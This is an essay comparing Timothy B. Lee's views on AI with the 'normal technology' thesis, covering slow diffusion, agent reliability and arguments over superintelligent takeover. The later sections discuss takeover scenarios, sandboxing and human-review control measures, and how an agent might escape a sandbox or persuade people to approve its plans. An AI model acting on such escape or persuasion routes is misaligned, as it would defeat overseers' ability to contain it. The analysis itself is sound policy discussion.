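# Timothy B. Lee and the view of AI as a normal technology

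## Who Lee is and what the normal technology thesis says

Timothy B. Lee is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence in *Understanding AI*, a newsletter he founded in 2023, and on the podcast *AI Summer*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are Princeton computer scientists who argued in April 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", meaning that it is powerful, like electricity or the internet, and that its effects will arrive over decades as people and institutions learn to use it. Lee makes similar arguments about how fast AI will change the economy and whether very intelligent machines would escape human control. He is not known to have endorsed the thesis by name, so the extent of his agreement can only be judged by comparing his reasoning with theirs.

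Lee worked as a staff writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, before studying computer science under Ed Felten at Princeton. According to *About Me*, he received his master's degree in 2010 and, as a student, helped create RECAP, software that helps people free court documents from the federal judiciary's paywalled records site. Narayanan and Kapoor now work at Princeton, though that is weak evidence that he shares their views. Lee later reported for Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox, then returned to Ars Technica before leaving in 2021 to write newsletters full-time.

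Lee wrote about self-driving cars for years. In 2010 he bet the writer Ryan Avent that Avent's newborn daughter would grow up to need a driver's license, and he won $500, according to the episode notes for Lee's *AI Summer*. In a reply to a reader under an August 2024 post in Understanding AI, Lee (the reply is evidently his) agreed that his years covering self-driving cars had "colored my thinking about LLMs", the large language models behind today's chatbots. He recalled that in 2016 everyone in the industry expected widespread autonomy within about five years, and that they were wrong.

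That experience did not make him dismissive of AI. In *About Timothy B. Lee*, which he wrote a few months after ChatGPT's release, Lee said that no earlier technology had surprised him as much, and he called the preceding three to five years of progress "stunning". He promised readers technical explainers alongside reporting on law, business and the labor market. Understanding AI now has more than 390,000 subscribers. On the podcast, which he has co-hosted with the policy analyst Dean Ball for much of its run, Lee has interviewed people with very different views, including Ajeya Cotra, who has funded research to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, and Alex Imas, an economist who doubts that AI will put everyone out of work. Guests' statements on the show are therefore not evidence of Lee's own views.

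### The thesis and its rival

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on 15 April 2025. Its stated aim is to present a worldview rather than defend a single proposition. They call the statement "AI is normal technology" a description, a prediction and a prescription.

"AI as Normal Technology" describes current AI as a tool and argues that picturing it as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. It predicts that transformative effects will take decades, that people and organizations will stay in charge, and that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems. The paper presents this as a median outcome and attaches no probabilities to it. It also argues that people should keep AI under control and can do so without drastic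 policies or technical breakthroughs. It recommends a policy of resilience, which means making society able to absorb and recover from harm instead of restricting who has the technology.

Because the thesis contains a prescription, part of the forecast depends on people doing what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. *Lab vs. Life*, a newsletter summary from Second Thoughts that the two reviewed in draft, reduces the essay to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and intelligent that it departs from the pattern of past technologies, and a choice by people to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop. Someone could share the prediction and be much more pessimistic about whether people will make that choice.

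The best-known rival forecast, *AI 2027*, had come out two weeks earlier. It is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with the blogger Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others, in which a lab automates its own AI research. Many superhuman AI researchers watch the training experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and give their computing power to better ones, so each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. This leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It emerges in relative isolation inside the lab while people grant the systems more and more autonomy. *AI 2027* presents this as a prediction and does not endorse the choices that lead to it.

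Such a jump, from roughly human-level AI to something vastly more powerful within months or a few years, is called a "fast takeoff". Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea outright in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, but they do not claim that progress will stop. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers.

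### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy because a new model must first go through several stages. Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, illustrates these with an example from law. Creating a new large language model is invention, and using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation. Ohm calls everything afterwards diffusion, but the original essay separates two steps here. The first is adoption, when lawyers decide to use the tool. The second is diffusion in a narrower sense, when firms and courts change how they work to fit the tool. For example, a firm might give junior lawyers different work or rewrite its rules on who checks a brief, or a court might set conditions for filings that lawyers prepared with AI.

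Each step has its own obstacles, and success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. Narayanan illustrates this with the bar exam in *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation based on the essay. A model can pass the exam, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so the score is evidence about the model but poor evidence about any product. The slides also give a way to measure each step and list the obstacles to it. The table below applies that scheme to the legal example.

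| Stage | Legal example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A new language model | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | A research tool that runs on the model | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps its users | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Lawyers start using the tool | Surveys | Learning curves and safety concerns |
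| Diffusion | Firms and courts reorganize around it | Economic indicators | Organizational change, laws and norms |

The stages also feed back into one another. A product needs a model to run on, but developers often learn how to improve the model only by watching people use the product. Second Thoughts shows how much this matters by contrasting AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed about three hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human in history. Waymo's cars took about twenty years to develop, because engineers have to test each version in painstaking field trials. On the normal technology view, most consequential work is more like driving than chess. Lee had spent years reporting on the self-driving industry.

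### What "normal" does not mean

The word "normal" caused enough confusion that Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) returned to it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They say it means neither mundane nor predictable. Nobody could have predicted the effects of cars and social media from the technology alone, because those effects came from the interaction between the technology and the people using it. The same has already happened with chatbots. AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not materialized by then. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like, which was "eerily accurate" about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he conceded in a conversation with one of them.

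Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. They found it strange that interest in the essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and disappointed many users. By their reasoning, neither a weak model release nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept the thesis.

This position means the thesis doesn't depend on each new piece of AI news, but it also makes the thesis harder to test, since the most visible evidence about AI no longer counts for or against it. Evidence from the later stages would count, such as a capable system spreading quickly through an industry without the usual delays. In a footnote, the authors also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement in the laboratory, with AI systems designing better AI systems.

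### What counts as agreement

The guide also contains a test for deciding who holds the view. The core of the thesis, the authors write, is a causal account of how AI and society interact, and no particular forecast belongs to that core. In their words, "if you share this causal understanding, you subscribe to the normal technology thesis." The account comes down to four claims:

- A long causal chain separates an increase in AI capability from its impact on society.
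- Benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when developers create it.
- Individuals, organizations and governments therefore have many points at which they can shape the outcome.
- Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and should, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

This test is easy to pass. Narayanan and Kapoor call their claim "very weak" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. Ohm, in Jotwell, likes the label partly because it puts up "a very big tent". He accepts it even though he thinks their policy views lean too heavily on resilience and give too little attention to the power of a few technology companies. If a law professor with those objections passes, a great many people who have thought about how organizations adopt software will too.

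The disputed claim is the one about outside limits. Someone who believes *AI 2027* can accept that today's chatbots do nothing for the economy until people use them, and still expect a self-improving system to get around every obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor say their account holds even if AI improves itself. A writer can think AI is progressing slowly without taking a position on whether they are right.

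They warn against seeking a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, because each is a coherent worldview and mixing them risks inconsistency. If their view is wrong, they say, it is probably wrong as a whole. Yet the same guide says that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can coherently accept one set and doubt the other. The economic argument is that better models will not overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can achieve control, by limiting from outside what a system can do, without first solving alignment, the problem of making the system's own goals match what people intend. They say achieving control in this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

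The second piece of advice is more useful for describing Lee's position. As a journalist who came to AI through the slow progress of driverless cars, he could easily accept the economic half of the thesis and have reservations about the other half. A single verdict on whether he "agrees" would hide that.

### The record of contact

Lee was arguing against AI doom before *AI as Normal Technology* appeared. The Understanding AI post that drew the exchange about self-driving cars dates from about 6 August 2024, eight months before the essay and a month before the pair's book *AI Snake Oil*, in which Ohm finds an early, undeveloped version of their case. Lee cannot have taken his view from either. He and the pair may have read each other's newsletters before then, but the dates are consistent with their reaching similar conclusions separately.

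Reason's 2024 review, *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi*, praised Lee for covering AI "like a normal newsworthy subject". The overlap with the phrase "normal technology" is a coincidence, since the reviewer was describing a way of doing journalism rather than a theory of technology.

Lee first responded publicly to the *AI 2027* debate on 1 May 2025, two weeks after Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. In *Three great articles on the modest pace of AI progress*, Lee (2025) wrote that he "did not find these predictions convincing", and said in the subtitle that there would be no fast takeoff in 2027. He recommended three articles by other people instead of writing a full rebuttal. The part of the post outside the paywall doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is one of the three.

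Lee's post shows that he, like Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the *AI 2027* scenario, but it is less clear whether he does so for the same reason. His title is about the pace of AI progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor insist that their argument does not need progress to be modest. By their own test, doubting *AI 2027* because the technology is moving slowly is not enough to share their view.

Direct contact came later, on 13 April 2026, when Lee and his colleague Kai Williams interviewed Kapoor for *AI Summer*. A week earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and held it back from general release. The episode was titled "Sayash Kapoor on Claude Mythos as normal technology", which attributes the framing to Kapoor. The archive of Understanding AI also has an entry dated 16 June for *Why AI hasn't replaced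 software engineers, and won't*, an essay from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In it they repeat that society can choose to keep humans accountable through norms, law and policy. The entry includes no comment from Lee. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter in turn recommends Lee's, according to its page on SideStack, a newsletter directory.

An editor can publish an essay because it is interesting, and an interviewer can invite a guest to challenge him, so neither act necessarily shows agreement. Lee's plainest statement on the subject is still from May 2025, and it is about *AI 2027*, not the normal technology thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that many people share their framework "implicitly", without naming it, so by their standard Lee would not need to say more to count as sharing it.

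## Why capable AI is adopted slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption comes mostly from software older than ChatGPT. They had earlier collected about 50 cases where machine learning was used to make decisions about people based on predictions of their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems used regression, a decades-old statistical technique, with a small set of hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. In its rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*) quotes this evidence at length before attacking it.

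Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is the main reason capable AI is adopted slowly. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to test it for every situation that might arise in use. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulation adds further delays, through the Food and Drug Administration's supervision of medical devices in the United States and the AI Act in the European Union.

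Organizations also have to change how they work. The technology publisher O'Reilly recounts that early factory owners gained little from electricity because they were used to one big central power plant. The large gains came when they realized they could send power to many small, specialized machines around the factory, which required no improvement in the electricity itself.

### The bet with Ryan Avent

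Lee drew up a similar list of obstacles to self-driving cars in 2010. *A Bet* (Lee 2010) sets out the terms of his wager with Avent, who thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive because self-driving cars would be ready before her sixteenth birthday in 2026. Lee doubted that consumers would get them before the 2030s.

He bet $500, with Tom Lee as judge, that on her birthday in 2026 it would not be possible and legal for someone without a license to get into a self-driving car in Washington, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there three or four hours later. The car had to be generally available to buy or to hail as a taxi, which ruled out research prototypes and limited regulatory trials. Nobody could help guide it, either from inside or remotely.

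These terms made the bet a test of adoption. A brilliant prototype would not have won it for Avent. Lee gave four reasons for expecting to win:

- Cars could not yet handle fog, rain and ice, and the human behind the wheel took over near pedestrians and cyclists.
- Turning a prototype into a product takes longer than people expect, because the public neglects and abuses what it buys.
- Juries would punish a carmaker with deep pockets even if its cars were safer than human drivers, so the cars would have to be much safer before companies accepted the risk.
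- Regulators would get the blame for deaths in cars they had approved, but not for deaths that an earlier approval would have prevented.

Lee was relying on the last of these if the others failed. He thought 16 years might be enough to solve either the technical problem or the legal one, but he expected them to be solved one after the other. He predicted that politicians would not start a serious debate until prototypes were about as safe as human drivers, and would then delay for several years.

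Lee won the $500. In March 2026 he invited Avent onto *AI Summer* to discuss the bet, and according to the episode notes, Lee was "right for the wrong reasons". He had expected regulation to be a major obstacle, but logistics and a long tail of edge cases (rare situations that a system handles badly) delayed the cars more. Edge cases are so varied that engineers need years to work through them.

That verdict is a little hard on his younger self, who identified the right obstacle but put too much weight on a different one. His list began with bad weather and unpredictable pedestrians. In a reply under the 2010 post, he called driving on typical roads in normal conditions "practically a solved problem" and wrote that the hard part was managing the ways a car could fail.

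The correction affects the comparison with Narayanan and Kapoor, who treat regulation as one of the main reasons consequential uses of AI spread slowly. Lee's best-documented case suggests that engineering and operations can delay a technology for many years even when regulation adds little to the delay. The case therefore supports their argument about safety better than their argument about regulation. It is also only one case, and Narayanan and Kapoor use it too, so their agreement with Lee on this point is not two independent pieces of evidence.

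### From cars to the rest of the economy

Lee's years of covering cars shaped how he thinks about language models, but his fullest argument about AI and jobs starts from software's limited effect on other industries. In *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment*, subtitled "Software didn't eat the world and AI won't either," Lee (2023) revisited the investor Marc Andreessen's 2011 claim that software was "eating the world". He listed the successful internet startups founded since 2009 and found few that had transformed an industry outside technology. Airbnb had a modest share of the lodging business, Uber was a marginal improvement on taxis, and people mostly went to the same schools and hospitals as before.

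Lee argued that Silicon Valley overestimates information technology and underestimates "the complexity of the physical world". Even an AI that knew everything about plumbing would need a body that could climb ladders and work in tight spaces. The humanoid robots of the time were slow or crushed what they picked up. A company that built a good enough robot would still need many years to manufacture enough of them to affect the labor market.

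He also argued that customers sometimes prefer a human worker. Starbucks could automate its coffee making, but its customers are partly paying for a person to make the coffee, and few parents would leave a toddler with a robot babysitter, however safe it was. Even where AI takes over part of a job, employment may not fall. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of American tellers changed little between 1980 and 2010.

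Some of this restates the diffusion argument. The point about human contact is different, because a preference for human teachers and doctors may never go away. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In 2023, Lee expected AI to have an impact perhaps bigger than the internet's, but concentrated in office work, with modest changes to most people's daily lives. He pointed out that inflation-adjusted output per person in the United States rose more in the 30 years before 1992 than in the 30 years after.

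The economist Brad DeLong reposted the essay three years later and wrote that Lee was taking "a well-deserved victory lap". The absence of mass unemployment by 2026 gives Lee some support, but it is also consistent with the disruption simply being late. The essay's claims about robots are the most vulnerable to improvements in robotics.

### Bug-finding and reliability

Kapoor appeared on *AI Summer* in April 2026, just after Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model was the obvious challenge to his view. According to Lee's episode notes, Kapoor compared the model to fuzzing tools, which find flaws by feeding software random inputs. Those tools caused similar alarm decades ago but ended up helping defenders more than attackers.

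The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since a company can run a bug-finder on its own code before anyone else does. But slow diffusion can also hurt defenders. A model may find a flaw in hours, but getting the fix onto every affected machine depends on thousands of organizations that update their software late or never, and an attacker needs only one that hasn't updated. The precedent is reassuring only if defenders get the tool first and act on what it finds. Anthropic's decision to hold the model back helped defenders get it first.

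Kapoor's second point was that the reliability of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, is improving four to ten times more slowly than their average accuracy. This comes from research he and Narayanan did with colleagues at Princeton, reported in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026). The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made the agents' tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

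The researchers wanted to separate how often an agent fails from how it fails. One of their measures is consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents are both 60% accurate. One solves the same 60% of tasks every time and scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of solving each task on any run and scores 0.04. A company can use the first agent safely by keeping it away from the tasks it fails, but it can't do that with the second, which could fail any task on any run.

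Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores agents on accuracy and on overall reliability, which averages consistency, robustness (coping with faults and rewording) and predictability (how well the agent's confidence matches its results). Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability does not measure how often an agent succeeds, and the agent that scored 0.69 failed five tasks out of six. On the GAIA benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Most agents coped well when a tool crashed but did worse when someone reworded a request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

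The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported from the preprint that reliability had improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on customer service. That is a gap of two to seven times, not four to ten. The preprint also contained an error that gave a consistency score of zero to any task on which an agent's results varied at all. The team corrected the error and blocked several ways agents could look up GAIA's answers. In the final version, reliability improved more on customer service than on the general benchmark. The lag remained after the corrections, but the multiple depends too much on the benchmark and the formula to be given much weight.

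### Why the last few percent matter

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at most long tasks. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the job, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 90% per step, it finishes a ten-step task about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes a ten-step task about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time.

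In a medical example Kahn describes, Kwansub Yun and Claire Hast chained together a mammogram reader with 90% accuracy, a transcription tool with 85% and a diagnostic tool with 97%. The combination scored 74%, the product of the three figures.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. An agent that notices a mistake and tries again will do better, so the calculation is too pessimistic for errors that are easy to see, such as a crashed tool. It is more accurate for errors the agent doesn't notice. On GAIA, agents have made little progress at telling which of their answers are wrong.

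In *New Paper*, the post introducing their research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that an agent working alone where the stakes are high needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy (three to five "nines") before its unreliability stops mattering. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Lee saw the same pattern in self-driving cars, where engineers dealt with ordinary driving early and then spent years on rare situations. The researchers' expectation is still a guess, and they acknowledge that agents would reach 100% in about three years if reliability kept rising in a straight line.

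An AI agent can be much less reliable and still be useful when a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues say this is why coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may be a good assistant but still be too unreliable to replace the person checking it.

### The case for fast diffusion

The AI Futures Project argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital buying a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training, while a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT just types in the question. The rebuttal cites surveys, most of them from 2024 and 2025, in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to help write code, and 51% of government employees used AI at least several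 times a week. Among legal professionals, adoption rose from 19% to 79% in one year. The AI Futures Project argues that language models can spread without any reorganization because they can fit into a job much as a human assistant does.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

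Lee's 2010 post helps explain why both sides have real evidence. He wrote that consumer electronics had advanced quickly because their failures generally weren't terrible; if a phone drops a call, "you just shrug". A chatbot's bad suggestion to a doctor is similarly minor if the doctor recognizes it as bad. By that reasoning, chatbots should spread quickly and autonomous systems slowly, which is roughly what happened.

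Even so, the surveys count against one part of the normal technology account. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety concerns and regulation to slow the adoption of AI in consequential work, and medicine is their leading example. If most doctors consult a chatbot about patients, AI is already influencing consequential decisions without going through those checks. The remaining safeguard is the doctor's own attention, which may weaken as the answers get better.

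The rebuttal also challenges the lesson from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel, so the two decades that engineers needed may show only that their systems learned inefficiently. Future AI could need far less data. This is a good objection to the idea that learning has a fixed speed limit, but it does not answer Lee's point about liability. Society lets a passable teenager drive but expects far more of a company that puts the same software in every car, and the company has to show that the software meets that standard even in rare conditions.

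The AI Futures Project's forecast depends mainly on how quickly AI labs, governments and armed forces adopt AI, not on hospitals or carmakers. Labs face little regulation, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as it works, so evidence about sepsis predictors has almost no bearing on them.

### The Remote Labor Index

Since those exchanges, agents have become much better at finishing whole freelance jobs. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real paid projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

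The rise from 2.5% is evidence against the view that unreliability would keep agents marginal. A client wants a finished project, so small errors that accumulate, as in the ten-step calculation, lower an agent's score on the index. As a rough estimate, if every project had ten independent steps, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would mean that the error rate per step had fallen from about 31% to 8%. Reaching 90% would mean cutting it to about 1%, a larger proportional reduction than the previous one. Progress could well continue at that pace, but even Claude Fable 5.2 fell short on more than half the projects, so someone still needs to check its work.

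The index measures what agents can do when researchers give them a project, but not how many clients would hire them. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI, which suggests that many potential users have noticed the problem. If agents start to succeed at nearly all such projects, the pace of adoption will be a sharper test of the competing views. If clients then move their work to agents within a year or two, the AI Futures Project will have been right about diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor's account and Lee's experience with cars imply that the shift would take much longer.

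## Why greater intelligence need not bring a takeover

Slow adoption is reassuring only if AI has to wait for people to adopt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI since the early 2010s, and his co-author Nate Soares think a superintelligent system would not have to wait. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it would take over the world and kill everyone, whoever built it. Lee reviewed the book that September in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. He breaks their case into three claims:

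- People are on course to build AI that is smarter than any human.
- Such systems will become very powerful in the physical world, not only on computers.
- Nobody knows how to make sure they use that power for good.

Most skeptics outside the AI industry say superhuman AI is too far away to worry about, while many people in the industry expect powerful superintelligence and hope to align it. Lee concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky and Soares on timing and alignment, but disputes their claim about how powerful AI will be. He thinks they "wildly overestimate" how much AI will transform the world and underestimate how easily people will keep control of it.

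### Lee's case against the claim about power

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA". It could then design living things for its own purposes, including factories that copy themselves, much as trees do.

Lee bases his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares on their own book. Its early chapters explain that engineers grow AI systems instead of crafting them. An automatic process adjusts the model until it works, and nobody understands the result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. If evolution ran again from a similar start, it would not produce the peacock's tail, and nobody, however clever, could predict what it would produce. Lee agrees, and asks why a superintelligence would be exempt from this limit. If living things are that complex, an AI designing one would have to test its designs in the real world, where experiments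 are slow and often fail. He thinks the same is true of wars, elections and cultural change.

This argument answers the one-week guess well, but it mostly concerns speed. Lee accepts that smarter people think of better experiments, so a superintelligence might need fewer of them. Causing harm may also take less foresight than building something useful. Someone who releases a dangerous virus does not need to predict who will catch it. Lee has written that biological threats might justify tighter surveillance and regulation of laboratories.

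He also objects to the chess comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares use repeatedly. Chess players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Both sides also start with equal pieces, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. In war, a general doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are. An AI trying to seize power would start with far fewer resources than governments and large corporations, which would not want to give theirs up.

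Lee's historical example is the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Their ideas were useless until governments enriched uranium and intercepted messages on a huge scale, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge of people cleverer than themselves. This shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. But these scientists wanted the Allies to win, so their example is weak evidence of what a much more intelligent adversary could do.

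Lee's last argument is that people would have AI to help them too. A person playing against a chess program can run a copy of it, follow its advice and win about half the time. The important question is therefore whether the best AI will become dramatically smarter than "humans advised by the second-best AI". Lee expects the first superhuman system to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, and he expects rival labs to match it within months. Users can also change how today's models behave through instructions or extra training, so Lee thinks that if one copy of a model went rogue, people could make other copies to help defend themselves.

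This argument depends on the gap between the best systems staying small and on the advisers being trustworthy. Lee accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that developers can't make AI predictably follow instructions, so he can't take trustworthy advisers for granted. The advisers wouldn't all have to be reliable, but they would have to avoid failing in the same way at the same time, which is a risk because labs train their models by similar methods. Lee also seems to overlook a problem with his chess example. The human can match her opponent only by playing whatever the program recommends, so she no longer makes the decisions.

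### The "fairly tight leash"

A year earlier, Lee had discussed an older version of the takeover story in Understanding AI's *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described an AI that repeatedly improves its own design, perhaps becoming superintelligent within days or minutes, and then takes control of the world.

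Lee replied that AI had already begun to improve itself without any such jump. He counted more than 30 places in Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 language models where the company had used earlier Llama-based models to filter or write training data. Yet the paper credited 736 people, up from about 170 for Llama 2. He thought coding agents might write 80 to 95 percent of the code for new models within a few years, but he expected no clear moment when they took over from programmers. He also doubted that there would be just one system. A single copy of a model can't make efficient use of all the computing power available, so a company that wants to profit from a model has to run many copies for many customers.

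Other writers, including Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, worry about a gradual loss of control to billions of AI systems. Lee answered that people can let a system choose tactics while keeping control of strategy themselves. A Waymo car can cross a double yellow line to get around a parked vehicle without asking anyone, but the passenger chooses the destination. A chatbot for scientists might point out that hacking into someone else's data center would finish an experiment sooner, but nobody has a reason to give it the power to do that.

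Several readers objected in the comments that competition would reward whoever removed humans from control. One wrote that a human chief executive or general would be a bottleneck because no person could absorb information and adjust a strategy as fast as a superintelligence. Another pointed to Ukraine, where radio jamming was already making it hard to keep people in control of weapons. He added that if even a few countries gave up that control, everyone else would feel the effects. Most people did not choose industrialization, but the countries that industrialized came to dominate the others.

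In a thread at Understanding AI, a writer who is evidently Lee predicted that people would keep AI systems on a "fairly tight leash". He argued that strategic decisions rarely need to be quick, and that many are choices between competing values, which people will want to make for themselves. A reader supported him by comparing an army of 1,000 robots with the same army plus a commander named Fred. As long as Fred only picks the targets, the reader argued, he hardly slows the robots down.

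Lee gave a fuller answer in mid-2025, in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He was responding to the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had warned that companies and armies might have to cut back on human checks "or risk being outcompeted". Lee had some sympathy with this worry after testing Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. It kept asking him for permission to do things he did not understand, and he soon began approving categories of commands in advance.

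Lee found a different safeguard more useful. Claude Code could reach only the files in its working folder, so it could not read his email no matter how many commands he approved. This follows the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving people and programs only the access their task requires. Lee argues that the principle works better for AI agents than for employees. A company can create a separate copy of an agent for each task, run it in a sealed-off virtual computer and delete it if the result is bad. If the result is good, the company can test it, have an experienced programmer review it and release it to one percent of users first.

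Lee thinks important decisions outside software will keep following a similar pattern, in which someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone acts. An AI might design a factory in five minutes, but building it will still take months or years. A month of review would add only about four percent to a two-year project. Banks and hospitals already accept a lot of slow bureaucracy because avoiding serious mistakes matters more to them than speed.

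Lee's argument is stronger than his readers' for factories, banks and hospitals, where a lack of time for human review is not a serious objection. His readers' objection is stronger where both sides act within seconds, as in a cyberattack or a battle. Fred is harmless to his own army only while the battle changes slowly enough for him to give new orders. Human review can also become a formality even without pressure from competitors, as Lee's experience with Claude Code shows.

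Another reader commented under the 2025 post that its methods also assume the agent can't hack its way out of a sealed-off computer or talk people into approving its plans. Lee had mentioned at the end of the post that he didn't really believe in fast takeoffs or superintelligence, and the reader reasonably thought he should have said so at the start. The post's methods protect well against a careless or moderately deceptive agent, but for a superhuman one Lee has to rely on the arguments in his book review.

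### Intelligence and power

Like Lee, Narayanan and Kapoor attack this claim, but they start by rejecting the word "intelligence". In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say the important property is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate.

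Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They describe the fear as being that greater capability will give AI systems greater power, and that people will then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence usually assume that a very capable system will become powerful, so they try to align it. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop capable systems from gaining that much power.

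Lee mainly predicts that intelligence will bring less power than people fear. Narayanan and Kapoor share that prediction, but they put more weight on what people decide to give AI systems access to. If the prediction is wrong, restricting a system's access may still protect people who would otherwise have no defense.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also go further than Lee, claiming that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. They admit that chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few other tasks. Where speed does matter, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the parts that require it and leave people in charge of the whole.

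The claim is nearly true by definition, since people with an AI can always do what it suggests. To make it more substantive, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human forecasters are already almost as accurate as the randomness of events allows.

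Forecasting has since become a close contest between people and AI. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines, in September 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots and found a statistical tie. The professionals' lead had fallen from about 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the limit if the bots stay level with the professionals, but their prediction will fail soon if the bots keep improving at anything like that rate.

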